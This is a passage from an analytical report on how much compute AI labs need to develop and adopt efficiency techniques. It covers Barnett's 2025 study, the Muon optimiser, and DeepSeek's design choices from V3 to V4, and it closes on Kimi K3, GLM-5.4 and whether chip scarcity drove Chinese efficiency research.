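Published reports of success at large scale greatly reduce this problem, because other labs only have to confirm the result. For example, labs no longer have to discover that mixture of experts works. The problem remains for the many papers that contain only small tests, and for techniques that leading labs have tested at scale without telling anyone.

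Confirming a result can still take a lot of compute. Suppose a lab plans a final run of 10^25 FLOP and wants to test each new technique with two runs a tenth that size, one using the technique and one not. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s deliver about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which is enough for six such comparisons if the lab uses the chips for nothing else. A lab with 10,000 chips could do about sixty. A follower that builds smaller models can check as many ideas as the leader because its tests can be smaller too, but it falls behind in testing if it tries to match the size of the leader's models.

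### What published innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining techniques found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main stage of training on large amounts of text. For each technique, he added up the FLOP of the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the combined speed of the chips.

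Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no FLOP. Most of these organise the same calculation across many chips. The result is mathematically identical, so checking it doesn't require a full training run. But they can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Sequence parallelism, which splits the memory load of long passages between chips, took a cluster about as fast as 350 H100s combined.

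For the other techniques, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The compute that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost of a typical innovation roughly doubled each year.

Barnett found that about half of the techniques would have been possible under a cap at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He drew the same conclusion about US export controls, since rival states already have enough hardware for this kind of work. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, so the finding is inconvenient for him.

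His table supports the overall fraction. If GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, between 19 and 21 of the 36 techniques fit under the cap, depending on two that are almost exactly at the limit. But those that fit are older. None of the eight techniques from 2024 fits, and their median is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, some sixty times the cap. The test of eight H100s covers only the 23 techniques for which he found hardware figures, none of them from 2024. The headline result therefore describes the previous decade's research better than current research.

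The conclusion about export controls doesn't depend on caps that tight, though. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 1,000 H100s can perform 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in three and a half days and complete the most compute-intensive set of experiments in the table in eleven days. Large Chinese companies have far more than 1,000 chips. If inventing techniques of this kind took no more compute than the experiments in the papers, the controls would hardly matter.

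Barnett acknowledges that his estimate doesn't cover all the compute involved. He counts only what the final papers report, which leaves out failed experiments. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, and each takes as much compute to test, three and a half days become five weeks. He also leaves out later work by other teams to confirm that a technique still works in large models, which can take much more compute than inventing it. And since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, he could not include techniques found only in those models, which may have taken the most compute to discover.

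In other ways, his figures may overstate the compute needed. The researchers mostly had plenty of compute and little reason to economise, so a lab under pressure could probably have got the same results with less. The figures are a minimum for the compute the researchers used, but a poor guide to the minimum they needed.

A more basic problem is that the study tests whether a lab has enough compute for each technique separately. A lab's rate of progress also depends on how many ideas it can try in a year, and a lab with a tenth of the chips can run fewer experiments of any given size. The study is good evidence that export controls don't prevent Chinese labs from inventing useful techniques, but much weaker evidence that the controls don't slow them down. Another lab has already discovered any published technique, so what matters to a follower is the compute needed to confirm and adapt it.

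### The Muon optimiser

Muon went from a public hobby project to some of the largest Chinese models in under two years, and most of the steps are documented. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024 in a contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting point was a 45-minute run on eight H100s, or six chip-hours. An individual could have rented that hardware. Muon alone made the record run at the time about 35 per cent faster.

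AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, while Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together. Any update to a matrix is a combination of directions, each with its own strength, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal. It replaces an update M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ. The idea is that weak directions can still matter for learning, and AdamW underuses them.

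Calculating that breakdown exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

about five times with fixed values of a, b and c. This procedure, called Newton–Schulz iteration, consists of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. The extra work as a share of training is at most T·m/B, where T is the number of repetitions, m the width of the model and B the number of tokens in a batch. For a model like Llama 3 405B, that is 5 × 16,384 / 16 million, or 0.5 per cent.

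The small tests did not show whether Muon would work in much larger models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested this in early 2025. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gain at first shrank as the models and the amount of training text grew. Parameters and internal values kept growing until they exceeded the range that a 16-bit format represents precisely. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster than AdamW early on but lost its advantage later. Adding weight decay, which the original version lacked, fixed this.

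Liu and colleagues made a second change because the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to a parameter is √(1/max(A, B)), so large matrices learn too slowly and small ones can become unstable. To correct this, they multiplied each update by 0.2·√max(A, B). This cancels the effect of shape and makes the updates about as large as AdamW's, so a follower can reuse the settings it has already found for AdamW and skip most of the tuning.

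To confirm the result, the team trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with both optimisers. It then trained Moonlight, an MoE model with 16 billion parameters, and an otherwise identical model with AdamW. The table compares the compute used in these tests with the contest's six chip-hours and the compute needed for a full-scale model. The figures are rough estimates, based on the 6 × parameters × tokens rule and an H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed.

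| Run | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the contest, 124 million parameters | not estimated | 6 |
| Moonshot's smaller models with both optimisers | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1,000 |
| Moonlight and its AdamW copy, up to 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10^22 | 23,000 |
| Moonlight, all 5.7 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10^22 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 million |

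The comparison with the AdamW copy alone would have taken eight H100s about four months. Muon would appear to need very little compute in a study like Barnett's, which counts the experiments in the original publication, because most of the compute needed to make it useful was used after that publication.

In the smaller models, Muon needed about 52 per cent of the FLOP that AdamW did, making it roughly twice as compute-efficient. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on HumanEval, a programming test, while the copy trained with AdamW scored 29.3. On a set of mathematics problems, Moonlight scored 19.8 and the AdamW copy 16.1. The two were almost equal on a general knowledge test (60.4 and 60.2), and the AdamW copy did better on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

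Moonshot also had to fit Muon into its training software. AdamW can update any fragment of a matrix on its own, while Muon needs the whole matrix, which in a large run is spread over many chips. In Moonshot's method, each chip collects the pieces, does the full calculation and keeps only the part it needs. *Dion* (2025) points out that the 0.5 per cent estimate assumes no duplicated work, whereas this method repeats the same calculation on many chips. The duplication could become a serious burden in a setup like Meta's for Llama 3 405B, which split the model across 8 chips in one way and 128 in another.

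*Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to luck. Older versions of two popular software packages happened to store data in a format that suited Muon, and later versions dropped that format. Moonshot's models consist almost entirely of small expert networks, so their matrices stay small even with a trillion parameters. Moonshot's way of dividing the work also spread Muon's calculations across the chips with little extra communication. A lab with a dense model and different software could have followed the same paper and ended up with a much slower training run.

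These obstacles have since shrunk. Moonshot released its code, and Nvidia has added a version of Muon for large clusters to Megatron Core, its free training library. A follower that waits can therefore skip part of the integration work, but it starts using the technique later.

A lab that adopts a published technique still has to decide what suits its own model, even when another lab has shared everything about it. In 2025, Moonshot trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon called MuonClip, which limits the scores that the attention step uses to relate tokens. These scores can grow out of control in large models. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for most of V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used Moonshot's weight decay and update scaling but left out the limit on attention scores, because its own attention design already keeps them from growing too large.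 It also runs ten repetitions of the Newton–Schulz step, eight with the original constants and two with others that bring the strengths closer to 1. Moonshot had tried ten repetitions but kept to five, because the extra accuracy didn't improve the model.

Later benchmarks give different estimates of Muon's gain. Wen and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 over a well-tuned AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's own figures also suggest a decline. Its fitted curves give a loss of 2.506·C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608·C^−0.054 for AdamW, where C is compute. Because AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, the gain falls by about 8 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, though the exponents are rounded, so the fall could be between 4 and 12 per cent. In the notation of the worked example on scaling, a is about −0.04, which slightly favours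 a follower.

But the decline may come from poor settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4 for Muon and similar optimisers from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, if researchers adjust the settings correctly as the model grows. The gain quickly disappears with the wrong adjustments. Published estimates for this range of sizes run from 1.1 to 2, and a lab still has to find out which applies to its own models.

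*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest public comparison, covering MoE models with 30 and 72 billion parameters and up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and, unlike AdamW, kept improving with larger batches. Larger batches let a lab spread each step over more chips and finish sooner. So even if Muon saves less compute in large models, it may be worth more to labs with large clusters, which would favour the leader. The comparison used only about a two-hundredth of the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

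A small efficiency gain can save a lot of compute on a large training run. If Muon makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training only 1.1 times as compute-efficient, it saves about 600,000 H100-hours, more than ten times what the entire Moonlight run used. With the same gain, a lab that trains with a hundredth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute would save about 6,000 hours, much less than the 23,000 that Moonshot's comparison took. The compute needed for a test depends on the test's size, while the saving grows with the final run, so a leader can justify testing for smaller gains than a small lab can. A small lab therefore depends more on others to run these tests and publish the results.

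### Dividing chips between research and customers

The number of chips a lab has can be a poor guide to how much research it can do, because the lab also uses them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and models that OpenAI never released, and only a small part went to the final training runs of released models.

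Alibaba appears to be in a very different position. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the technical work on the company's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that meeting delivery demands consumed most of its resources. He contrasted this with the large amount of compute OpenAI devotes to next-generation research, Bloomberg reported.

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and uses five sevenths of it for research, as OpenAI did in 2024, while the follower uses only two sevenths. The leader then has 25 times as much research compute. If experiment compute is part of absorptive capacity, this ratio matters more for learning from published work than the ratio of total compute.

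The comparison is loose. Lin gave no figures, and as a research manager he has an interest in saying that his team needs more chips. Epoch AI's estimate is for 2024, and OpenAI has gained many customers since. Alibaba also sells cloud computing to other companies, so its split is a poor guide to that of a lab like DeepSeek. A lab that publishes its weights can leave some of the serving to other companies with chips, which can run the model for their own customers.

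A follower can also free compute for research by making inference more efficient. If it uses 70 per cent of its chips to serve customers and halves the compute needed for each answer, it frees 35 per cent of the total and can more than double its research compute, as long as demand doesn't grow. A lab that uses only 30 per cent to serve customers would gain about a fifth from the same improvement. Efficient inference therefore helps most at labs with the smallest share of compute left for research.

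## How Chinese labs cut the compute their models need

A chip can be limited by its arithmetic speed, its memory or the speed of its links to other chips, and a technique that reduces the demand on one often increases the demand on another. DeepSeek has published techniques for reducing each of these demands, in enough detail for outsiders to recalculate many of the figures. Most of the techniques build on ideas that others had already published. DeepSeek's contribution is usually a change that makes the idea work in a very large model, though a few of the techniques are more original.

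### Arithmetic: many small experts

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11.5 times as much compute as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model was still the strongest open base model available.

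The two companies used nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters. A gain of 11.5 times from MoE is plausible, though this comparison can't establish it because the models differ in other ways too. V3 activates 3.1 per cent of its routed experts, and the formula that Ant Group's Ling team fitted would give such a model a gain of about 12 times at V3's budget, if it still holds so far beyond the team's experiments.

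All but the first three of V3's 61 layers contain 256 routed experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A small router scores the 256 for each token and picks the best eight. Earlier MoE designs, such as Google's GShard, used larger experts and sent each token to at most two of them. Dividing the same parameters into smaller experts requires no extra arithmetic and allows far more combinations. There are about 410 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 256. If the experts were four times as large, the same amount of computation would cover 2 out of 64, which allows only 2,016 combinations. The shared expert can learn what is useful for every token, so the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

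DeepSeek took the basic mixture-of-experts (MoE) design from Google researchers. In a paper from early 2024, it divided the experts more finely and added a shared expert. It then used both changes in DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active for each token.

V3 also has a new way to balance the load across experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding those experts take longer and the other chips have to wait. Labs usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias that the router adds to its score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underloaded one. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their results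 get. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

### Arithmetic: 8-bit numbers

When DeepSeek trained V3, 16-bit arithmetic was still the common choice for large models. The H800 can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers (FP8) twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Using FP8 leaves the FLOP count unchanged but can reduce the chip-hours.

Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. In the format that V3 uses, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Training software therefore rescales each matrix so that its largest number fits. If one number in a matrix is 1,000 and many others are around 0.001, the software multiplies them all by 0.448 to make the 1,000 fit, and the small numbers round to zero.

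DeepSeek limits this damage by rescaling small groups of numbers separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. It uses one scale for every 128 numbers in the intermediate results and one for every 128-by-128 block of parameters.

DeepSeek also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers in a matrix multiplication. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. V3's training software therefore moves the running total to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and continues the sum there in 32 bits. The most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, stay at higher precision.

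To check the method, DeepSeek used it to train two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training. Nvidia had already built 8-bit arithmetic into its chips, and other researchers had trained smaller models with it. Rescaling in small groups closely resembles microscaling formats, a published standard that Nvidia was building into its next generation of chips. DeepSeek added the workaround for imprecise sums and, by its own account, the first proof that 8-bit training works in an extremely large model.

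That proof took a lot of compute. The larger test model was similar to V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens, once in each format, takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly 8 per cent of the compute used to train V3.

### What the $5.6 million covers

News reports and papers often give V3's cost as about $5.6 million, a figure from DeepSeek's own report. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and the remaining training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

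DeepSeek states in the same passage that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs, so it leaves out the comparison of 8-bit with 16-bit training. It also leaves out salaries, failed ideas and the training of the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

The calculation also treats the chips as rented by the hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about 54 days of pretraining. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, buying them would have cost around $61 million, excluding servers and networking. An hourly price reasonably spreads that expense over several years of use, but a lab still needs the whole cluster before it can start.

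*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's cost of $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published an itemised cost, so it is unclear whether the two figures cover the same things. The comparison with Llama 3.1 is more reliable because it uses the same measure for both models.

A lab that copies V3's published design can skip most of DeepSeek's experiments, so its total cost would be closer to $5.6 million than DeepSeek's was.

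### Memory: latent attention

When a language model generates text, each attention step compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more the model takes from that token's value. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so it stores them in a KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again for each new one.

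V3 runs 128 of these comparisons, known as heads, in parallel in each layer. With standard attention, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

128 × (128 + 128) = 32,768 numbers per token per layer

That comes to about 4 megabytes per token over 61 layers, at two bytes per number. A single conversation at V3's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens would need 524 gigabytes, while an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

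V3 avoids this with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2. It works as follows.

1. The model multiplies a token's internal representation, which has 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix. The result is a vector c of 512 numbers, and only this vector goes into the cache.
2. Further learned matrices can expand c into a separate key and value for each of the 128 heads.
3. The model doesn't need to carry out this expansion for every cached token. If W is the matrix that turns c into a key, then q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c. The software can apply W to the query once and compare the result directly with every stored c.
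4. This shortcut fails if the key also encodes the token's position. Rotary embeddings rotate each key by an angle that depends on where the token stands, so there is no single matrix to move over to the query. V3 therefore stores a separate key of 64 numbers for position, which all the heads share.
5. Each head adds the match on content to the match on position, and uses the total to decide how much to take from each token.

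The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token per layer, 57 times fewer than with standard attention. The same long conversation needs about 9 gigabytes.

A factor of 57 overstates the advance, because few developers of large models still used standard attention. In grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023, several heads share one key and one value. With eight groups, a common setting, this method stores 2,048 numbers per token per layer, 3.6 times as many as V3. But sharing keys and values tends to make a model somewhat worse, while DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as standard attention.

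Latent attention saves memory but needs more arithmetic. With the shortcut, each head works with vectors of over 500 numbers instead of 128, so it does about four times as many operations per cached token. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile during text generation, because memory is the bottleneck. Latent attention helps when a lab serves customers and during reinforcement learning, but it does little to reduce the compute for pretraining.

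Compressing a matrix into a smaller one is an old mathematical technique, and the position encoding also came from published work. DeepSeek seems to have been the first to combine them, and *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) credits the combination to DeepSeek-V2. It has a better claim to be an invention than any other technique in V3.

V3 also learns to predict the token after the next one, an idea that DeepSeek adapted from work by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. DeepSeek did this mainly to improve training, and the part of the model that makes this extra prediction can be left out afterwards. But it can also draft the second token, which the main model then checks. When the draft is right, the chip reads the parameters roughly once to produce two tokens.

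### Bandwidth between chips

MoE reduces arithmetic but adds communication between GPUs, because the GPU that holds a token has to send it to the GPUs that hold its eight experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. GPUs in the same server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink, while GPUs in different servers use InfiniBand, a slower network.

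The H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, cut from 900 on the H100. In practice, DeepSeek got 160 gigabytes per second from NVLink and 50 from InfiniBand. H100 clusters commonly use the same InfiniBand speed, so that figure has little to do with the export version of the chip.

At these speeds, the chips took about as long to exchange data as to compute. If they had done one after the other, they would have been idle about half the time.

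DeepSeek's first remedy was to limit each token to experts on at most four servers. The router adds up the two highest expert scores in each server, picks the four servers with the highest totals, and chooses the token's eight experts from those. If experts were chosen at random, a token would go to 5.3 servers on average, so the limit removes at least a quarter of the traffic between servers. V2 already had a similar limit.

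Each chosen server receives one copy of the token over InfiniBand and passes it to the right GPUs over NVLink. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, so it can deliver each copy to an average of 3.2 experts in the time InfiniBand takes to receive it. Four servers could therefore reach up to 13 experts in the same time, but V3 uses only eight. InfiniBand was therefore the tighter limit for this traffic, even with NVLink cut to less than half its speed.

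The slower NVLink matters more for tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs split each matrix and constantly exchange partial results. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism. To fit the model into GPU memory, the software discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, and keeps a running average of the parameters in CPU memory.

The other remedy was to communicate and compute at the same time. DeepSeek divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips, and text passes through the stages in sequence. Chips in the last stages therefore sit idle when a step begins, as do those in the first stages when it ends. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, reduces this idle time by feeding in text from both ends. It also pairs the forward pass of one piece of text with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one while it exchanges data for the other.

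DeepSeek gives formulas for how long each chip sits idle under different training schedules. If a forward pass through one stage takes 1 unit of time, a backward pass takes 2, and communication takes none, each chip waits 45 units per step under the standard schedule, 15 under ZeroBubble (published in 2023), and 14 under DeepSeek's DualPipe. A lab could therefore get nearly all of the reduction in waiting from the older method. DualPipe's main advantage is that it transfers data between chips while they calculate. To do this, it has to keep two copies of the parameters and use 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for data transfers instead of calculation.

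DeepSeek's H800s did about as much useful work per hour in training V3 as Meta's unrestricted H100s did in training Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took about 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and the ratio between their FLOP is almost the same. V3's FLOP and chip-hours imply an average of about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 35 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak. Meta had the easier task, since a dense model needs much less traffic between servers, but it trained with 16-bit numbers. The speed DeepSeek gained from 8-bit arithmetic probably helped make up for the time lost to MoE and slower links.

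For V4, DeepSeek dropped the limit on servers and improved the overlap instead. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that divides the experts into small waves. The chip starts calculating as soon as the tokens for one wave arrive, while the tokens for the next wave are being sent and the results of the last one are being returned. DeepSeek credits several published systems with the idea of overlapping these steps, to which it added the finer division. In ordinary inference, it measured a speedup of 1.50 to 1.73 times over strong software without this overlap. The speedup reached 1.96 times when small batches left little calculation to overlap with the communication. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

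The same report gives a formula for how much bandwidth is enough. To process one token, an expert in V4-Pro performs 6 × h × d operations, where h is the width of the model and d the width of the expert. The chips exchange 3 × h bytes for this. Dividing the two gives 2 × d, or 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 163 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to hide communication fully behind computation. That is roughly what DeepSeek got inside an H800 server, and more than three times what it got between servers. More bandwidth than this helps little, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to use the space for something else.

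### Long texts: V3.2 and V4

Even with a small cache, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. For a text of L tokens, this takes work proportional to L², which becomes most of the model's computation when it reads whole code repositories or reasons at length. DeepSeek's later models mostly address this problem.

V3.2 uses sparse attention. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was the only change to the design of the model before it, and DeepSeek added it by training the existing model further, which avoided a new run from scratch. A small component, the "lightning indexer", gives each earlier token s a score with respect to the current token t:

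I(t,s) = Σ w · ReLU(q · k)

Here q and k are short versions of the query and key, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the sum runs over small heads with weights w. The full attention step then uses only the tokens with the highest scores. If it keeps 2,048 of 131,072 earlier tokens, it does a sixty-fourth of the work.

The indexer still has to look at every earlier token. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that the indexer's work still grows with L², but with a much smaller constant because its vectors are short. DeepSeek also runs the indexer in 8-bit arithmetic. Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache, since any stored token might be needed for the next query. OpenAI researchers published a form of sparse attention in 2019 that used fixed patterns to determine which tokens the model looked at, whereas DeepSeek's version learns which tokens to select.

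V4 shortens the list of stored tokens, which reduces both the indexer's work and the cache. It alternates between two kinds of layer.

- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache into one entry for every 4 tokens. At a million tokens that leaves 250,000 entries, from which the indexer selects 1,024 in V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models.
- Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to use all of them.

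Both kinds of layer also use the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. The selection method comes from V3.2, and the idea of sharing one key and value among all heads comes from a 2019 paper by Noam Shazeer at Google. The main new idea is combining light and heavy compression.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10 per cent of its KV cache, while the smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the FLOP and 7 per cent of the cache. The published dimensions allow a rough check on the cache. Each compressed entry takes 576 bytes, plus about 64 for the indexer in the sparse layers. Dividing each entry's size by the number of tokens it represents and summing over all 61 layers gives about 4.9 kilobytes per token. The table compares that with other designs of the same depth that store 16-bit numbers.

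| Attention design | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 heads | 4.0 MB | 4,000 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 250 KB | 250 GB |
| Latent attention, as in V3 | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| Compressed attention, as in V4-Pro | 4.9 KB | 4.9 GB |

V4-Pro's cache is therefore about 2 per cent of the size of the grouped-query cache, which matches DeepSeek's own figure. Part of the saving comes from storing most numbers in 8 bits.

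The saving in arithmetic applies only to long texts. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters against V3.2's 37 billion, so on a short question it does about a third more arithmetic per token. At a million tokens it needs only 27 per cent of V3.2's total, which means attention and the indexer took at least four fifths of V3.2's arithmetic at that length. A lab that runs AI agents for hours would therefore gain far more from this work than one whose customers mostly ask short questions.

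Compression may reduce accuracy. In a test of finding particular passages in a long text, V4-Pro scored above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million, according to the Hugging Face post *DeepSeek-V4*. Models with uncompressed attention also tend to get worse as texts grow longer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

DeepSeek's V4 also stores the parameters of its routed experts in 4 bits each. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

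### Larger training runs

DeepSeek used these savings to build bigger models. Training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times V3's total.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
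| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro took about a quarter as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B, a model nearly two years older. The usual rule for estimating training compute undercounts V4's compute in particular, because V4 trained on texts of up to a million tokens.

V4-Flash is the better measure of how much more efficient DeepSeek became. It took about three quarters of the compute used to train V3. Its base model still beats that of V3.2, a further-trained version of V3, on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. V3.2's base model scores higher on some, including MATH (60.5 against 57.4) and the programming test BigCodeBench (63.9 against 56.8). DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It credits both better data and better design for the improvement, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

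Larger runs also brought new problems. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return V3's training to an earlier state, but V4's loss repeatedly jumped. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters helped. This adds about 20 per cent to the training time while it is active, so the software switches it on only after a jump and later switches it off. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

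For V4, DeepSeek also repaired a published idea that broke down in larger models, as Moonshot had done with Muon. Hyper-connections, published by other researchers, widen the path that carries information from layer to layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It fixed this by requiring the numbers in the mixing matrix to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to 1, which prevents the signal from growing as it passes through the layers. With optimised software, the wider path makes the pipeline stage in which it runs take 6.7 per cent longer.

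### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

Other Chinese labs have made similar claims with less evidence. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and can read a million tokens, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Moonshot claims that the new design delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot's figure depends on the test and baseline it chose.

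Outsiders can't calculate Kimi K3's training compute either. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the model's active parameters at about 104 billion but notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of chips, the chip-hours or the amount of training text. At that size, each trillion training tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so K3 used more compute than V4-Pro if Moonshot trained it on more than about 15.5 trillion tokens.

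K3 also borrows from American work. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* traces K3's MoE layers, which use 16 of 896 experts per token, to Nvidia's LatentMoE. This design compresses each token before sending it to the experts, which reduces the data chips must move. K3's attention draws on Mamba, a type of model that summarises everything it has read in a fixed-size memory. Moonshot's version keeps the queries, keys and values of a Transformer and adds a gate that controls what the memory retains. Moonshot also changed how information from early layers reaches later ones, because adding up all the layers' outputs dilutes each layer's contribution in a very deep model.

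GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 23 November 2026, saves memory by running each token through 28 of its layers twice. This makes the model deeper without adding parameters. It has about 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai claims that it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026). The second pass requires more computation, so the design mainly suits a lab that is shorter of memory than of processing speed.

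The idea of reusing a model's layers goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to the Russian article *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), Z.ai found that models trained this way from the start did worse than ordinary Transformers with the same compute, so it trained its finished GLM-5 further to use the layers twice. In a controlled test with a 30-billion-parameter model, Z.ai reports a clear improvement for about 10 per cent more training compute.

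Z.ai hasn't released the weights or full benchmark results, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison with larger models. One early independent test suggests that GLM-5.4 is inefficient. On KingBench 4, it took 431 minutes and used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which took 109 minutes, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Z.ai acknowledges that the model tends to reason for too long, and writing 15 times as many tokens can easily cancel out the compute its design saves on each one.

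## Whether scarcity caused the efficiency work

Chinese labs have had fewer chips than their American rivals and have published a lot of work on saving compute. Many commentators conclude that the shortage caused the work, and some add that the US controls therefore backfired. This reasoning combines three different claims:

- The shortage changed the direction of Chinese research, so that more of it went into saving compute.
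- The shortage raised the total amount of innovation.
- The shortage left Chinese labs better off than they would have been with all the chips they wanted.

A lab that is short of chips might move half its researchers from video generation to inference software. This changes the direction of its research, but the lab isn't inventing more than before, and it would probably still do better with more chips. Evidence that scarcity changed a lab's direction is the easiest to find, but it doesn't establish that scarcity made the lab more inventive or left it better off.

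### The theory of induced innovation

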